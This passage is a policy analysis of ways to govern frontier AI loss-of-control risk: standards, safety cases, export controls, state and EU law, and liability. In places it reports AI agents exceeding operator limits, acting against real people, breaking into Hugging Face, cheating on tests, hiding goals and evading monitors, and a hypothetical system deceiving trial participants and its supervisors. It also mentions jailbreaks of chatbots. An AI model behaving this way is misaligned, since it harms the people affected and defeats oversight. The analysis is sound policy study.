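The Obernolte-Trahan draft would fund the American testing centre, which has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including today's models. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

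According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't among those examples. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, so it is unlikely to write a standard that would halt American companies.

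The centre has begun to address loss of control anyway, through guidance on incidents. In October it and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. It advises companies to give agents as little access as the task needs, watch for ways a model's weights could be copied out, and be able to shut agents down fast. It also advises them to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weak points in their security. After an incident, companies should notify the government and check the containment before restarting.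 These practices would help to contain a misbehaving agent, but they give no guidance on when a model is too dangerous to train.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the government, does more testing than standard-writing and can't block a release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's first public overview drew on two years of tests, including tests of autonomous behaviour.

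The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published standards for managing AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that these mainly cover narrow systems and largely predate frontier AI. Under the standards, an organisation begins by stating what its system is for, which is hard for a model that can attempt almost any task.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest on loss of control, one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must work out how harm could occur, estimate the risk and compare it with a level they set in advance. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests miss some of what a model can do or someone gets round the safeguards. However, they may give the estimate as a label such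 as "moderate" instead of a number, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often leave out the margin.

### Limits on the risk itself

Nuclear and aviation regulators are stricter and limit how probable a given harm may be. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that one plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Between those figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it was worth.

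An AI company under such a limit would list the ways its model could lead to the harm, estimate the probability of each step and combine them. If the overall estimate exceeded the limit, the company would add safeguards and estimate again. For a biological attack, different assessors could each judge how much the model helps with one stage, from the idea to the release, so that nobody could easily steer the overall estimate.

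Company frameworks use capability thresholds as a stand-in for limits on acceptable risk. These thresholds depend on what a model can do and mostly leave out how likely anyone is to do harm with it. They are also loosely worded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase too vague to enforce consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a good threshold is one on which separate evaluators with the same resources would agree.

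A fixed limit would also help with the gradual build-up of risk, which Ziosi and colleagues compare to boiling a frog. Many companies assess only how much risk a new model adds to the risk from older or rival models, so each addition can look small while the total keeps growing.

People who want a limit on extinction risk disagree widely about what it should be. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts from a nuclear meltdown, for which an acceptable chance might be 1 in 10 million a year. Because extinction is far worse, Russell arrives at a limit between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, in an interview quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). The AI Futures Project's illustrative ceiling of 1% a month for each company comes to about 11% a year, more than ten million times Russell's higher figure. Russell's limit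 would stop frontier development on almost any estimate that takes the risk seriously, while the group's ceiling would let it continue under supervision. Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*.

The same comparison has begun to appear in public debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a hypothetical Boeing head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The analogy fairly reflects how much risk people tolerate, but it is weaker on evidence, because Boeing could calculate its figure from long experience of how aircraft fail, while the AI figures are personal judgements.

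That difference is the main objection to numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists others, including that a company may be tempted to produce a conveniently low estimate, and concludes that for now a limit should inform decisions but not determine them. This is reasonable advice for a regulator who doubts the numbers, but a limit used this way can't stop an unwilling company.

### Safety cases

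A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The method dates back to the nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. The developer has the burden of proof, so the case fails if nobody understands a danger well enough to rule it out.

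The simplest argument a developer could make about loss of control is that the model cannot take over, because it fails at tasks a takeover would require. This argument worked well for older models, but it weakens as models pass more tests of those tasks.

The developer could instead argue that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to escape them. To support this, a team might instruct a model to misbehave and count how often the monitors catch it. The argument then holds only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would in a real attempt, and if the monitors remain good enough for the next model.

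The last resort in a safety case is to argue that the model has good goals and so would not try to cause harm. This is the only argument left for a system that could defeat every safeguard, and it has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's stock-market filing, as quoted by Kornbluh, warned that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A company that cannot verify how its models behave couldn't honestly complete this kind of safety case.

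Someone outside the company also has to check the developer's safety case, which is its argument that its product is safe. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that frontier AI does not yet have certified outside assessors or agreed ways to measure loss of control. Without them, no one is qualified to reject a company's safety case.

### Why a clean record can't show that extinction risk is low

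Suppose a regulator set the limit at a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and a company offered a trouble-free record as proof that it met the limit. If the true annual chance is *p* and each year is independent, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The regulator wants a record long enough that a system right at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of achieving it by luck. So *n* has to satisfy 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 299 years. For small risks, the number of years needed is close to 3 divided by *p*.

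| Annual limit | Clean years needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 (British nuclear, "unacceptable" above this) | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million (British nuclear, "broadly acceptable" below this) | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's looser figure for extinction) | about 300 million |

Confirming even the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% a month would take 299 months without a takeover, or about 25 years, while its example covers a transition of 18 months. The four years since ChatGPT came out have passed without an AI takeover, but by the same calculation that rules out only annual risks above about 53%. The actual risk could be far lower, but the record is too short to show whether it is.

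Aviation has the same problem, since proving that a type of aircraft fails no more than once in a billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the combined risk. If two backup systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only if the failures are independent. AI safeguards may fail together, because a capable model trying to evade one of them will also be trying to evade the rest.

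A company might try to save time by running 300 million copies of a model for one year. But the copies share the same weights, so if one has a hidden goal, they all do, and their good behaviour is closer to one trial than to 300 million. Testers also can't give a copy a real chance to seize power, because the test itself could cause the catastrophe. A model with a hidden goal could pass every test if it can recognise when it is being tested.

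Regulators can tighten the rules after a crash, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. Any safety record that people can read will therefore show no extinction, however high the risk was. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the record starts again with each new model.

Any figure for extinction risk therefore comes mostly from argument and judgement. Ziosi and colleagues say the lack of historical data makes loss of control harder to measure. Regulators elsewhere use expert judgement when data are scarce, but they seldom have to reconcile expert estimates that differ by a factor of a million.

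### What testing can establish

Tests are much better at finding faults than at proving that none exist. A single failed run shows that a fault exists, but it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of the same kind.

Realistic tests are becoming harder to run. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of an incident, first reported in August, in which agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. The institute paused its riskiest tests in this area, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it had resumed most of its work by October. To learn how an agent behaves in the real world, testers have to give it some access to the real world, which is dangerous.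 UK AISI has also caught models cheating on its tests, so a good score may show less than it seems to.

Oversight matters more as tests become harder to trust, because a monitor can stop an agent whose faults the testers missed. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned that ways of checking on models could weaken as the models improved. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) found that this is happening. The institute tracked the properties that make frontier models possible to oversee and found many of them weakening, some faster than it had expected.

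This finding is a serious problem for safety cases. A developer whose model is too capable for the first argument has to rely on safeguards, and these results suggest that the safeguards are getting weaker as developers come to depend on them more. The trend isn't inevitable, because developers could choose to build models that are easier to monitor, though they would have to accept somewhat lower performance if more opaque designs worked better.

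### The case for imperfect tests

Supporters of testing can reply that it should not be judged by whether it prevents extinction. Most dangers are not hidden by a clever adversary, and outside testers find many of them. In November the Government Accountability Office reported that investigators posing as attackers had got four leading chatbots to plan a bombing and a power-grid attack. According to Kornbluh, the plans were workable and each took less than 12 hours. Developers can fix faults like these once they know about them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between generations, from minutes to several hours, although they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

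Tests can also change what a company does before release, as OpenAI's findings about Astra did in August.

The other part of the reply is that work on standards and testing now would make a later law easier to carry out. As Bullock notes, an agency can't build expertise in a few months, so a legislature that acts after a frightening incident will need testers, definitions and methods that already work. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed giving federal agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI, including for loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. That deadline is plausible only if much of the work has already been done. Khan adds that with roughly five frontier companies to cover, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

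The reply is convincing for misuse and clumsy misbehaviour, but weaker for a model that hides its goals, where passing a test could do harm by making everyone more confident. Khan also warns that if Congress cancels state AI laws on the promise of federal tests that don't exist yet, the country could end up with neither.

### How standards and testing do on the four tests

Standards can be adopted across borders more easily than laws, and governments already run an international network on AI measurement. Coverage is still patchy. Meta declined to sign the EU Code in 2025. According to NIST, the American centre finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only after its public release.

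Safety standards and outside testing may come too late to prevent loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how companies decide to start using a new model internally before release. New guidance also takes time. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the agency's incident guidelines as future work. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027.

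A safety standard constrains a company only as far as buyers, courts or regulators enforce it. Buyers can switch to another company and courts mostly act after the harm, so neither can reliably stop a training run. Even under OpenAI's proposal for compulsory federal testing, which Khan examined in June, testers could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline.

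A safety case requirement could hold back a dangerous system for longer than any of the company promises, because it has no end date. The system would be held back until someone could show that it was safe, whether that took one year or thirty. The reviewer would need the power to reject a weak case and the nerve to keep rejecting it while the developer's competitors moved ahead.

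## Government powers and laws that already exist

No outsider can yet reject an AI company's safety case. But in June 2026, US officials used an export-control law to get two frontier models off the market within hours. California and the European Union also have binding laws on frontier models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The Trump administration had promised to leave the AI industry alone, but it now wanted to see such models early. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409. Executive orders direct federal agencies in using their existing powers, but they can't create new duties for companies unless a statute allows it.

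The White House's 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have gone further, because the order relies on no statute that would support a compulsory scheme.

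The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The choice of test matters more for extinction risk, because a model that could automate AI research or hide its goals would qualify for review only if it was also good at hacking. The most capable models probably will be good at hacking, so the government may well see them, but its testers won't be looking for those other abilities.

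### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

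Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and their report had reached the government. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

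The legal basis has three parts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology. Under the department's rules, releasing such technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had sent such letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China but, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, had never sent one this broad.

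The legal argument is weakest on whether letting people use a model exports anything. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

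Another problem is that the letter applied to foreigners from every country, while the rule it cited covers military-intelligence users from a set list of countries, including Russia and China. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the authority plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build cyberattack tools. But Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

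The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after they became unavailable.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to important models and computing power to test them.

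### Why some analysts call this licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No legal order required this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

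The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The government decides which models need review, who gets them first and when they can be released to the public. Companies are free to refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Analysts elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as involuntary preapproval, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also calls it a de facto licensing scheme. The White House had denied in June that it was overseeing models at all, in a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding.

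"Licensing" fairly describes how the two companies behaved that summer, but outsiders can see none of the criteria, deadlines or appeal routes that an ordinary licensing system publishes. The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would store the models in high-security environments, log everyone who had access, and have officials from several offices review them. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

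The system also deals with release, which is too late to prevent a loss of control inside the company. An export order can have some effect inside a company, because it can bar foreign staff from working with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem, and American staff could carry on. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants companies to disclose any system above the government's threshold, at any stage of development. Officials would then learn of a dangerous model sooner, but they would still need a power to stop it.

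### Other powers on the books

The Institute for Law and AI's July 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, considers whether the US government could use existing law to track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. Its short answer is "no", but it includes some deliberately far-fetched options, several of which could provide part of this oversight.

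It ranks the Defense Production Act first. The act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defence, a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. It contains several relevant powers:

- The president can demand information from companies. In 2023 President Joe Biden used this power to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests.
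- The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies, which then have a defence against antitrust suits. The survey suggests using this for agreements to pause training or limit its growth. It would protect a joint slowdown better than guidance from federal agencies, because the defence also works against private parties.
- The president can allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory the government could give scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order the others to put different work first.

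The allocation power comes closest to controlling training, but it is also the least tested. No president has used it since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used a related power in the act to get more masks and ventilators made, but the survey finds little precedent for using such powers to stop production. The act also lapses unless Congress renews it, so a plan that relies on it still depends on Congress. The version the survey examined ran only to September 2025.

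A more drastic possibility is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. In a war or national emergency, the president can close or seize certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, and the wording might be broad enough to include the computers in a data centre. If so, the president could shut data centres down, but no president has ever used the section and nobody knows whether a court would accept that reading.

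Consumer protection law is slower. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The commission could argue that releasing a model without proper safety work is unfair. Its settlements in past data cases have made companies accept outside audits and even delete models. The survey describes this as a possible stopgap, but the commission would have to proceed company by company, and it has little experience with national security.

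The government could also put safety conditions in its contracts. Courts would probably allow this, and the conditions could extend to a contractor's business partners, but a company could avoid them by giving up federal work. Copyright law might even halt training by accident. If a court found that a developer had trained on 100,000 pirated books, damages could reach $15 billion, at up to $150,000 a book, and an injunction could stop large training runs until Congress stepped in. According to the survey, Congress would probably do so quickly, but the injunction would at least force it to legislate, and the new law might include a licensing requirement.

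### California, New York and the European Union

The binding laws passed by legislatures other than Congress have a firmer legal footing because they were written for AI. They measure training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use (FLOP).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) |
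| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | For the most capable models: test them, assess and reduce major risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
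| Can it stop training? | No | No | No, but the European Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can fine developers since August 2026 |

SB 53 gives some legal weight to the company promises described earlier, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a promise to pause would bind a company only until the company removed it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, which is more than the federal framework is known to require. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone,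 or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

New York nearly enacted a stronger law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to California's. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too.

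The penalties differ more than the duties. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in worldwide turnover $1.5 billion, or 3%. The EU can also withdraw a model from its market, which few developers would want to lose. But that power does not cover a model that an American company trains in the United States and keeps for its own research.

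The EU's incident reporting rules also have a gap. OpenAI's agents damaged nothing physical when they broke into Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act would not have required a report of the break-in, because "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has recognised the problem in its guidelines.

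### Attempts to override the states

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has to pass the federal law first. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would block some state laws for three years.

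An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the administration has turned to the courts. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law has little to do with extinction, but a broad ruling against it could also weaken state laws on frontier AI. Federal preemption doesn't apply to the EU, though the US government can still press it to relax its rules.

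### The dispute over acting without Congress

The argument for using existing powers is mostly about speed. The Commerce Department sent one letter and the models became unavailable that night, while Congress has spent years on AI without passing a frontier AI law. Even the Center for American Progress, a fierce critic of the administration, accepts that another president might have restricted Mythos too. Some useful steps can also be voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to a proposal for companies to share models with materially new abilities with federal testers a few weeks before release.

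Critics object most to the lack of due process. The June letter was secret and gave no details of the danger. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting out of concern for safety or because of a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other.

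Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". People who want a halt might find that encouraging, because it means the government already has a reason it could use against any frontier model, if it wanted to and the courts agreed.

The courts might block the use of these powers. In the 1990s judges struck down export rules on publishing encryption software because they violated free speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech. Legal doubt matters less in a short emergency, when a company is likely to comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did. If a halt lasted for years, companies would have time to sue and get a ruling.

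Executive action is also easy to undo. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office. In May 2025 his administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list. That rule might have given it a sounder basis for its action against Anthropic 13 months later. State and European laws are harder to repeal, but legislators have so far not included a power to stop training in them.

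### Existing powers and laws on the four tests

The main strength of existing government powers is that companies must obey them. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, which no company pledge or technical standard could have achieved. So far, these powers have been used only to control who may use a finished model, and the powers that might apply to training are untested.

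The June letter also came three days after release, and long after Anthropic had begun using the model internally. Officials could use existing powers earlier if they knew what was happening inside the companies. California's reports on internal use may help, but they are summaries that the companies write themselves.

Existing powers and laws mostly cover only companies that need the American or European market. The White House left open models, whose weights anyone can download, out of its framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

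The main weakness of existing powers is how long they could sustain a halt. The only forced withdrawal of a frontier model lasted 19 days and ended when the company and the government reached a deal. A president could keep such an order in place for longer, but a halt lasting years would depend on continued support from that president and any successor.

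## Liability and insurance

People can already sue a developer whose AI system harms them, and they don't need a president's support to do so. A developer that expects to pay damages may take more care to prevent harm. Some legal scholars think this incentive could achieve much of what a regulator would.

### How the threat of damages works

Tort law lets people sue over harms that don't involve a broken contract, such as injuries in a car crash. It affects behaviour by making whoever creates a risk pay for the resulting harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives an example in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s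 Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of $80 billion, so the bet is bad for the world even though the company expects to profit.

If the company had to bear that loss, it would have a reason to make the system safer or to wait. The main attraction of liability is that officials would not need to know which precautions work. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the companies understand their models better than any agency does, so the law should give them a reason to use that knowledge.

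Current law does this poorly. A victim usually has to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the harm. Published safety standards can help prove this, but a court would not count "don't build the model" as a precaution, just as after a crash it asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A company that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if those tests were not good enough.

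Weil would apply strict liability, under which the company pays for harm its AI causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and they could decide that building frontier AI is also "abnormally dangerous".

### Why extinction defeats ordinary damages

Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, but liability fails as an incentive well before that point, because a company can't pay more than it has. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. A company that can't pay what it owes is "judgment-proof", and Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond its ability to pay. Insurance raises the limit only a little. Weil told Filan that policies tend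 to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths.

### Weil's answer: damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when a company causes an accident that could easily have been far worse, courts should make it pay punitive damages for the risk of a huge disaster, in addition to compensating the victims.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. The victims would split that amount as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

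This example treats the accident as certain. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the damages would have to be ten times larger. In general:

*D* = *p* × *L* / *q*

Here *D* is the punitive damages, *p* the chance of the disaster that nobody could pay for, *L* the loss it would cause, and *q* the chance of an accident small enough to compensate. Weil's longer version, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the total among victims and raises a victim's award when preventing that victim's injury would have done more to reduce the risk of the larger disaster.

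Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a compensable accident:

- The loss from extinction is 8 billion × $10 million = $80 quadrillion.
- A one-in-a-million chance of that loss is worth $80 billion.
- Dividing by the one-in-a-thousand chance of the accident gives $80 trillion.

No company could pay $80 trillion, which is 8,000 times the largest policies Weil describes. Making the extinction risk smaller doesn't necessarily lower the damages, because they depend only on the ratio between the chance of extinction and the chance of a compensable accident. If both were ten times lower, the damages would still be $80 trillion. Bringing them down to $1 trillion would require 80,000 compensable accidents for every extinction. Weil accepts this limit and writes that 1,000 "warning shots" per catastrophe would let damages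 cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With $10 billion policies, that would cover a disaster that kills about a million people.

Punitive damages would still give the company in this example some reason to prevent an accident. If a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything after the accident, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that is an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would have reason to spend up to about that much on prevention. That is only an eightieth of the $80 billion risk it imposes on everyone else. Both probabilities are invented, so the example isn't evidence of how likely extinction is, and the value of $10 million a life leaves out future generations.

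### Objections to the near-miss approach

A more serious problem is that the most dangerous models may cause no near misses. The system in the drug trial was caught because it misbehaved early, for a small goal. If a model waited until it could take over, nobody would have grounds to sue before then. Weil concedes that liability works badly if companies expect few warning shots. In the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also agrees that companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The adjustment in the longer formula is meant to prevent this, but a jury would have to estimate how much fixing the visible fault would have reduced the hidden danger.

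*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that such awards would send companies a clear enough signal to make them more careful. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Juries could also get individual cases wrong without undermining the incentive, provided their estimates weren't consistently too high or too low.

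Filan raises a different difficulty, which is that company leaders who press on may think the risk is tiny, since extinction would kill them too. The threat of damages can deter selfish leaders, but it has less effect on those who wrongly believe a disaster won't happen, because they don't expect to have to pay.

Existing law is another barrier. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In the drug-trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. They have also never based such an award on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislation is more likely to do so, partly because judges couldn't drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone.

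### Compulsory insurance

To counter overconfident leaders, Weil would require companies to insure a model before they train or deploy it, with more cover for more dangerous abilities. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it should be more cautious than the developer. A company could go ahead only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself.

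Nuclear power is the main precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American plant operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, and the public bears most of the risk above the cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit, nobody else would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter rules, but does not regard this as a substitute for regulation.

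Weil rejects the cap, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should face the cost of the worst outcomes. The argument is sound for disasters a company could partly pay for, but the cap makes little difference for extinction because the company's assets already limit what it can lose.

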